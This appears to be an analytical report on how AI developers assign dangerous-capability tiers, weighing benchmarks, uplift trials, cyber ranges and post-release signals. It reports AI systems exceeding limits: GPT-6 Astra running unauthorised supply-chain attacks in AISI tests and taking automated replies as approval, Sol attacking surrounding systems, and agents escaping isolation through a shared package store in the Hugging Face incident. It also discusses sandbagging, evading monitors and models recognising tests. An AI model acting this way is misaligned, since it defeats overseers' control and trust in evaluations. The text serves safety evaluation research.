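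METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably sound, since nothing suggested that Sol was far ahead of its rivals. But the scores came from the company whose model was being assessed, and an argument from trend is least reliable for a model that breaks the trend, which is the kind of model it is most important to catch.

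METR returned to the problem on 20 November with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

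The models did worse when they had to use judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results matter for the automation of AI research because a model that replaced a company's research staff would have to choose good problems as well as solve them. A long time horizon on checkable tasks cannot show that a model can choose good problems. Weak judgement matters less for the other part of Anthropic's threshold, a doubled pace of progress, because models with weak judgement might still speed up research a great deal if people chose the problems.

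### Expert-led tests

Unlike a fixed benchmark, an expert can notice a promising answer and pursue it. A virologist, for example, can ask follow-up questions, spot an error that would ruin an experiment and judge whether an idea is new. The Frontier Model Forum regards expert-led tests as stronger evidence than automated ones, though slower and more expensive.

An expert may recognise and correct a model's mistakes, so an expert's success with the model does not show that a novice would succeed. Expert tests are therefore better suited to thresholds about skilled or well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can stand in for rare specialists, which few people other than such specialists could judge.

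With so few testers, the results depend heavily on who they are and how long they have. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with Astra before its public release and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Finding no dangerous ability in four days is much weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold than finding none in twenty, though finding one on the third day would have been just as convincing as finding it on the twentieth.

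### Trials with novices

In a human uplift trial, researchers give a model to some people but not to others and compare their results. This is the most direct way to test whether a model has crossed a threshold for helping novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest such trial in a physical laboratory.

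The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

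The trial's preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial lost most of its statistical power because the work was so hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

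The trial found some signs that AI helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated the success rate with AI on a typical task at 1.42 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers added it after the trial to compensate for the low completion rates. Even so, it makes a very large effect on novices less likely.

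That is useful evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the final two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Many may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

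A trial like this also takes too long to decide a new model's tier. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and the developers had released stronger models in the meantime. Such a trial is better used to calibrate quicker tests. The models in the trial did well on biology benchmarks, yet participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Developers that set a threshold by benchmark scores should know how large the gap is between those scores and a model's helpfulness to users, and whether it is closing.

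### Simulated environments

For cybersecurity, testers can build a practice network, known as a range, and have a model attack it. This tests whether the model can carry out a whole attack, in which each step depends on the last, rather than only answer questions about the steps. A range without the staff and alarms of a real company can make an attack look easier than it is. A model could also fail because of a quirk of the range that a real attacker would never meet.

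Ten runs per version were enough for the UK AI Security Institute to show that two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, can complete the attack in a network-attack range. An early version finished the range in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) finished it in 6 of 10.

The newer version succeeded in six of ten runs and the older one in three, but these counts alone do not show a change in capability. Fisher's exact test takes the nine successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between two sets of ten runs. The two-sided result is p ≈ 0.37, which means that two equally capable versions would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

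These results also don't show that the versions were equally capable. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would have needed more than 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This matters for rules that require a new assessment when a model becomes "materially" more capable. A developer with ten runs of each version could miss a doubling of the rate and truthfully report that it had found no significant improvement.

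### Measurements of real use

Developers can also measure how well their models do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed at tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

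Such figures are much more direct evidence about the threshold for automated research than benchmark scores are, because they describe the work that the threshold covers. But the tasks aren't a fixed sample. Researchers probably give agents the jobs they expect them to do well, which would make the agents look more capable than they are. The success rate could also stay flat while ability rises, as researchers come to trust the agents with harder jobs. Only OpenAI has the underlying records, so outsiders cannot easily check for either effect.

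Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from real work show how badly benchmarks mislead. He finds that agents at OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks there than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest, and that the gap is growing. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives reasons for the gap, several of which METR had acknowledged. METR's tasks had to be suitable for automatic scoring, involved no other people or agents, and rarely penalized mistakes. METR also reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that models do worse when someone judges their work as a whole.

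This criticism is strong for thresholds about replacing researchers, who must be reliable at messy work, but weaker for thresholds about cyberattacks. Breaking into a system is often a self-contained task with an obvious test of success, much like a benchmark problem, and an attacker who can retry does not need a reliable tool. Evidence that agents struggle with ordinary office work therefore offers little reassurance that they can't hack.

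Evidence from real use also comes too late for some dangers. Nobody can wait to see whether a model's users build a biological weapon, so any decision about that threshold has to rest on indirect evidence. In cybersecurity, developers already have direct evidence from a real incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which showed that they could breach a real company. Results from a practice range could only have suggested this.

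### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well, which is becoming harder to defend. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) raises the possibility that capable ones will hold back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so this result shows that the model can hide its ability but not that it chooses to.

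According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also did slightly worse on some biological tests, and thezvi wondered whether it was holding back, a possibility nobody would have needed to consider a few years ago. There is no direct evidence that it was, and chance or a side effect of training could explain a small drop.

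Underperformance damages a "below threshold" finding far more than an "above threshold" one. A model can't fake a success that the testers have properly verified, but it can fake a failure. It also breaks the arithmetic of repeated runs. Suppose there is a probability s that a capable model would hold back throughout a test, and that it otherwise succeeds with probability p on each run. The chance that it fails all n runs is then:

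s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^n

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but the first part stays. If s is 10%, a capable model has at least a 10% chance of passing as incapable, even after a million runs. After 29 failures, which would normally rule out a 10% success rate, that chance is about 14% instead of 5%. Nobody knows the value of s, and it may be close to zero for today's models. Testers can estimate it better only with other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test.

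Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is now. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models when the models believe no one is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for long-term goals. Both may be right, since models may not be doing this now even if developers are becoming less able to check.

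In its work on Sol, METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional test before release cannot determine whether models misbehave less or just hide it better, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

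## What has moved models between tiers since 2025?

Since 2025, developers have usually raised a model's tier as a precaution, adopting stricter safeguards when they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability but before they could prove the model had it. GPT-6 Astra's case began the same way in August 2026, but OpenAI kept testing until it was prepared to say that the model had crossed the threshold.

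| Case | What prompted the change | Whose evidence | Already public? | What the developer claimed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cybersecurity, 2025 | Higher scores on tests of key skills | Google DeepMind's | Yes, in preview | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4, weapons, May 2025 | Gains in weapons-related knowledge | Mainly Anthropic's | No | Could not rule the threshold out | Filters on dangerous requests, stronger security for the weights |
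| ChatGPT agent, biology and chemistry, July 2025 | Models approaching the High threshold | Mainly OpenAI's | No | No definitive evidence, treated as High | Refusals, monitoring, account bans |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, February 2026 | Stronger coding and security results | Mainly OpenAI's | No | No definitive evidence, treated as High | Monitoring, vetted access for advanced work |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | A few days of evaluations and expert assessments | OpenAI's | No | Could not rule out Critical | Paused work, isolation, monitoring |
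| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, 1 September 2026 | Further benchmarks and attacks on real software | Mainly OpenAI's | No | Meets Critical | Limited access, monitoring of users' tasks |

### The cases before Astra

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. It described the step as precautionary and provisional because it had not established that Opus 4 had this capability.

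OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In June, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI had already described how it would strengthen its safeguards and expand its testing.

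Outsiders mainly tested ChatGPT agent's protections. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI's government partners also tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Such tests can show that a safeguard is weak, but not whether the model needs it.

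When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it became the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again said it lacked definitive evidence of the ability and was acting because it could not rule it out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cybersecurity, a weaker signal than reaching the critical level. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might.

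A developer can easily defend a precautionary claim, because it only has to show that its doubt is reasonable. But the doubt can last a long time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 14 months after ChatGPT agent launched, still treated the company's newest model as High in biology "precautionarily". Astra had passed the warning level on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI writes that Astra "reaches" High in biology, without mentioning there that the classification is a precaution.

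### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August did not put Astra in a new tier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had not yet made a final determination.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards anyway. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also protected the weights more strongly, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. Some of the delay came from a separate event, the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI had paused certain training. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back, and four days later it announced the Critical determination.

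One piece of evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The benchmark is built from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to exploit the flaw in a working attack. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if any of five attempts succeeds completely.

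The score was probably inflated. The flaws were public, so Astra's training data may have included them or published attacks on them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but succeeded partly by recalling a different published flaw and using that instead.

OpenAI responded by building a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and used far less computation. Because of the flaws' timing, memory is unlikely to explain the gain. However, all 20 flaws were in V8, and OpenAI built and ran the test itself. The benchmark also supplied flaws that someone else had found, whereas OpenAI's threshold concerns flaws that nobody knows about. Astra did find two unknown flaws during the test and use them in an attack, which is more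 relevant to that threshold.

OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both with strong built-in defences. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Given the public release, Astra adapted its attack in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

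These results fit the Critical threshold much better than the benchmark scores, because the flaws were unknown and the targets were real. But OpenAI's first route to Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the company describes two. It also reports that Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges based on components like those in its own internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on those components. Extending the results from two targets to many is reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in wide use. It is still a judgement, and OpenAI presents it as one based on all the evidence.

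According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI declined to give a release date when it announced the determination on 1 September. It began releasing Astra on 3 September and published the system card the same day, so outsiders who had not tested the model could not examine the detailed evidence before the release.

OpenAI limited what most users could do with Astra. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor could also pause a user's task if the model seemed to be acting without permission. Vetted defenders could apply for Daybreak Blue, an access scheme with looser limits. When OpenAI tested requests to demonstrate an attack on a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard limits and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Someone with access only to the standard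 product would therefore see very little of the ability that put Astra in the Critical tier.

### What outsiders found

Before Astra's release, the security company Irregular tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that attackers using the model could pose "meaningful risk" to real systems, but says Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

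The other outside tests listed in the table covered different questions or came later. None of the published findings places Astra in a tier.

| Outside body | When | Version and conditions | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Before release | Sealed test environments without public internet | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Before release; fuller findings on 28 September | Pre-release model, cyber filters off, simulated internet | Attacks outside the permitted scope; how easily its reasoning can be monitored |
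| Apollo Research | Before release, over three days | Near-final version, with its reasoning visible for two days | Deception and sabotage |
| SecureBio | Before release | Pre-release versions, including one trained not to refuse, plus versions with safeguards | Biological abilities and safeguards |
| AISI | Findings published on 1 December | Safeguards off, simulated company network | Ability to break into a hardened network |

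Irregular's result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's determination, because both of OpenAI's routes to Critical involve hardened targets. Neither company explains the difference. One possible reason is that OpenAI gave Astra more help, including web access and many subordinate agents. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened".

Irregular's negative result is also limited, because its hardest category contained only seven challenges, none of which Astra solved. If those seven were a random sample of similar targets, Astra's true success rate could still be as high as about 35%, using the same 95% calculation as for repeated failures. That is much too high to show that hardened systems are safe from Astra. Still, someone who had only Irregular's findings could reasonably have left the model in High.

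The Critical determination therefore rested mainly on OpenAI's own expert tests. OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details because some of the flaws may still be open. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders have the most trouble checking the strongest evidence for the tier.

In September, AISI published findings on how Astra behaved in a simulated test. The institute gave the model difficult security challenges in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and sometimes took an automated reply as approval.

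Clearer instructions greatly reduced violations. OpenAI's system card gives figures from an earlier report of AISI's tests: 60 violations in 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and two in 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% rate is well below the later figure of 29.2%, so the two reports probably cover different runs or count different things.

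These findings cannot establish Astra's tier. Other AI models simulated the systems it attacked, so attacks that succeeded might not have worked on real software. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, which may have changed its behaviour. But the findings are directly relevant to the safeguards a Critical model needs, because OpenAI worries about unauthorised attacks by the model as well as attacks by its users. Astra never tried to attack off-limits systems in OpenAI's own test, but it sometimes did in AISI's, which used a different scenario.

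AISI published separate assessments of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, but its comparable evidence on Astra came in December, three months after the release. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models received only a goal and had to work out their own methods. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to succeed, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and $168.

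Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 76%, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Zero Energy is the best outside support for OpenAI's determination because it resembles the second route to Critical, in which a model finds new ways to attack a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. But a setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI meant to protect. The network also had no staff watching for intruders, and one important Windows defence was off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise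 any hardened organization today", quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### The tier that Astra did not reach

OpenAI kept Astra below Critical in biology, the tier for models that could help experts create novel threats. The decision rested partly on four tests, three of them new, in which models predict the results of protein and virus experiments. Astra scored below the warning level on all four. It came closest on the older test, scoring 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 on the same test.

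That is fair evidence that Astra had not made a large leap in biological design. It is weaker evidence that the model was below Critical, because OpenAI had to choose the warning levels without knowing how scores on these tasks relate to real danger. The company calls the levels preliminary and says they were difficult to set for the three new tests, on which it consulted 14 outside experts.

OpenAI was also retiring two older tests. In one, some versions of the model had inferred a hidden rule from a variable's name. The company published Astra's scores on both tests alongside the new results, and those scores were also below the old warning levels. Readers can therefore see that the change of tests did not produce the "below Critical" result.

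### Anthropic's revised biological threshold

Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, between versions 3.0 and 3.4 of its policy.

| Date in 2026 | Policy or finding | Test for CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 takes effect | Could the model "significantly help" threat actors? |
| May | Version 3.3 | Could it "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise? |
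| 9 June | Anthropic finds that Claude Mythos 5 has not crossed CB-2 | The May wording |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 takes effect | Still whether it could stand in for rare specialists |
| August | Anthropic's *Risk Report* again finds CB-2 not crossed | Still whether it could stand in for rare specialists |

In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sentence closely resembles the February wording, but even under that wording it would not have settled whether Mythos 5 met the CB-2 threshold, because CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a model might give significant help only with known ones. Under the May wording, Anthropic could accept that the model gave significant help and still find that it did not replace the specialists a weapons team would need.

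Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification that better reflects the danger, and there is a good argument for that view. Skilled biologists already get significant help from search engines, scientific software and ordinary research assistants. If "significant" covers any large saving of time, a model could cross the threshold without making a new weapon much more likely. The new wording focuses on whether the model can replace rare experts, because a shortage of them might be what stops a well-funded team.

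The objection is that a model can remove that obstacle without replacing anyone. Suppose a project needs four person-years of specialist work within one year, and the team has only two specialists. A model that doubled their output would make the project possible, even if it were useless without them. That is clearly significant help, but whether it counts as substitution depends on how one reads the new wording, because the model has done the work of two more specialists without taking over either specialist's job. The revision therefore replaces a judgement about how much help is significant with a judgement about what counts as a substitute.

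A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology if it can enable an expert to create a new threat, which is closer to Anthropic's old wording than to its new one. A model that made experts more capable but could not stand in for them could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. Comparisons of the two companies' "not crossed" findings have to allow for this difference.

Anthropic revised the threshold's wording before it published its June finding on Mythos 5, but the dates do not show why. A company preparing to release a stronger model has reason to settle an ambiguous threshold first, whether it wants the new test to be accurate or lenient. Because the wording changed first, readers cannot tell from "not crossed" alone whether Mythos 5 would also have passed under the February text. Anthropic could answer that by applying both wordings to the same evidence, much as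 OpenAI published Astra's scores on its old and new biology tests.

### Downgrades and upgrades after release

None of these cases lowered a model's tier or raised the tier of a model that was already public, and no developer appears to have announced either kind of change. Some of the original decisions may still have been wrong, because a developer that never reassesses a model won't discover that its tier needs correcting.

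The Gemini alert came closest to an upgrade after release, but it did not change the model's tier. Anthropic's November determination on automated research concerned the company's overall progress and did not change any released model's tier. The Zero Energy results could not have raised GPT-6 Astra's tier, because the model was already in the highest one. The same test supported OpenAI's original decision to keep GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for months, below Critical.

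Precautionary classifications are the most likely to be downgraded, because better evidence could remove the doubt behind them. OpenAI says that laboratory studies with human participants "may ultimately change" its decision to treat Astra as High in biology. Anthropic described the Claude Opus 4 safeguards as provisional, which also left room for a reversal. But a developer has little reason to pay for such a study once it has built the safeguards and is about to replace the model. The results might arrive when few people still used the model they applied to.

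A newer model can enter a lower tier than its predecessor without any downgrade. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models from the same generation as Astra, and treated both as High in cybersecurity. These were new determinations about different models, and they matched the tiers of their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI did not test Luna separately for Critical abilities in biology, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High. If OpenAI had underrated GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have underrated Luna for the same reason.

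## Which signals should reopen the classification of a deployed model?

A model can become more dangerous after release even if nobody changes its weights. Users connect it to new tools, learn how to prompt it and let it work for longer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that new tools or responsibilities can leave earlier test findings incomplete. The tier based on those findings can then go out of date.

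### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's score can depend on its harness, the software that passes the model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In this benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. On the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

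ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, every model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's features. At low effort, the respective scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Astra also cost less to run with OpenAI's features, so anyone watching only for larger computing budgets would have missed the improvement.

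OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in public use. Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled the company because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI raised the scores by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history. Sol then completed all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

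A developer that finds a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a harness that helps the model remember earlier work should repeat its dangerous-capability tests with that harness, because remembering earlier work is useful in almost any long task. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous capability itself. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nobody can infer from them how much a better harness would help with a cyberattack.

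### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

A deployed model's tier depends on its capabilities, not its safeguards, so only evidence of greater capability changes the tier directly. If a filter fails or the model disobeys instructions, the developer may urgently need better safeguards, but the model may still belong in the same tier.

OpenAI used to combine capability and safeguards in the score that decided whether it could release a model. Under the first edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI scored models before and after mitigations, and could release only those that scored "medium" or lower after mitigations. A broken safeguard could therefore have changed that score. In 2025, OpenAI moved to the High and Critical capability levels and made adequate safeguards a separate condition.

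A model's behaviour is a poor guide to its ability. OpenAI tested whether Sol and Astra would attack surrounding systems when given very hard or impossible security tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is more capable and belongs to the higher tier.

| Finding | Evidence of | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets past a filter and obtains help the developer already knew the model could give | Weaker safeguards | The safeguards |
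| A user gets past a filter and obtains help the developer's tests had not revealed | Weaker safeguards and greater ability | The safeguards and the tier |
| The model attacks a forbidden system and fails | Worse behaviour | Training, monitoring and access |
| The model breaks into a forbidden system that has strong defences | Worse behaviour and possibly greater ability | All of these, including the tier |
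| More people ask for dangerous help | Greater demand for misuse | The safeguards |

Misbehaviour can still affect a tier indirectly, because cheating or deliberate underperformance makes test results unreliable. Unreliable results are a good reason to reopen the classification, even before anyone shows that the model is more capable than the developer thought.

### Signals inside the company

Further training is the most obvious internal signal, but it causes many false alarms, since an update may only change a model's tone or fix a minor fault. Developers therefore look for "material" gains, but a company could stay below any such threshold by releasing several small updates. If a 15% relative rise in the success rate on a test triggers a new assessment, five successive updates that each raise the rate by 10% would never trigger one, although together they would raise it by 61% (1.1^5 ≈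 1.61). Comparing each update with the last fully tested version solves this problem.

New tools are a reason to reopen a model's classification when they let it do something it could not do in the original tests. Access to a calendar rarely affects a dangerous capability, but being able to run code often does. A developer that reviews only the tools it supplies could miss the danger, because users can add their own and models can write more. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate experiment, the model built game-specific search programs, planners and small software libraries.

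A larger computing budget can reveal abilities that appear only after long reasoning or many attempts. But spending more does not always improve results. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for about $48,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. A developer could also set a low limit for each session and overlook users who run hundreds of sessions at once. A useful trigger would cover the total budget a serious attacker could afford.

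Rechecking a model after a set period can reveal changes that nobody reported, such as better prompting techniques. Most of these checks will probably find nothing new, and a company can meet the deadline by just repeating its old tests. A scheduled check is useful only if it uses the best tools and methods available at the time.

Early policies relied more on fixed measures, such as Anthropic's 2024 triggers based on effective compute and six-month intervals. Regular risk reports have since replaced them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, found that Anthropic announced the new schedule without saying that it had dropped the compute trigger.

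The old compute trigger could warn a company before it had run any tests. But it would have missed the improvements on ARC-AGI-3, which came from changing the harness and took no additional training. Regular reports can cover such changes. Other developers promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for evaluation frequency. That company said it typically repeated evaluations as a model neared or completed training and "may choose" to re-evaluate some models under a revised framework.

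Unexpected test results deserve attention whether they are high or low. A high score may reveal a new ability, or it may come from leaked answers or cheating. A low score may mean that the testers used poor software, as OpenAI discovered with Sol. Companies have much less incentive to investigate a low score on a test of weapons knowledge than on a prestigious benchmark, but they should investigate surprising failures on both.

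Productivity gains inside a company are most relevant to thresholds for automated AI research. They can show that a model is speeding up real work, but new staff or more computing power can produce similar gains. The company can also choose a measure that makes the effect look smaller. If the gains come from an unreleased model, they may be weak evidence about the one the public is using.

### Signals from outside

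Independent tests can find abilities that the developer's own methods missed. They can also raise false alarms if they are flawed, or miss an ability because the developer gave the testers too little time or access. After release, outsiders usually test the product with its safeguards on, so the model may fail a test only because the safeguards worked.

Users try far more combinations of tools and prompts than any test team can. Their discoveries are most convincing when someone else can confirm them, as with software flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used this specialised model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classified as high severity. The finding could not raise the model's tier, because OpenAI had already rated it Critical. A similar discovery with a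 model rated High would be a good reason to review its classification.

A user's discovery can also overstate what a model can do, since a skilled researcher may have done the hardest part. Users who find something valuable may keep it secret, and companies can discourage reports by making them difficult to submit or threatening people who test the limits. Wider access makes discoveries more likely. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it also opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to all customers of its programme for advanced security work. This was a sensible time to retest the older model, even though its capabilities had not changed.

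Misuse reports show what people are attempting and which safeguards they have defeated. OpenAI told CNA that attempts to misuse AI were increasing, but this may reflect changes in attackers more than changes in models. A report is relevant to a model's tier if the model supplied a step that the attackers could not have managed without it. Attackers can hide that step by dividing the work among several accounts or models. A company that monitored less would also find fewer cases, so a simple count would favor it.

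OpenAI lists post-release monitoring, outside research and experience with other deployed models among the sources it may use to assess risk. The list is reasonable, but OpenAI can still decide that none of these sources requires a new assessment.

### The Hugging Face incident

Real incidents can be strong evidence of a model's ability, but they are hard to interpret because a single event may reflect a powerful model, weak safeguards and dangerous behaviour all at once. All three were present when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

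OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of those tasks were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used a shared store of software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet.

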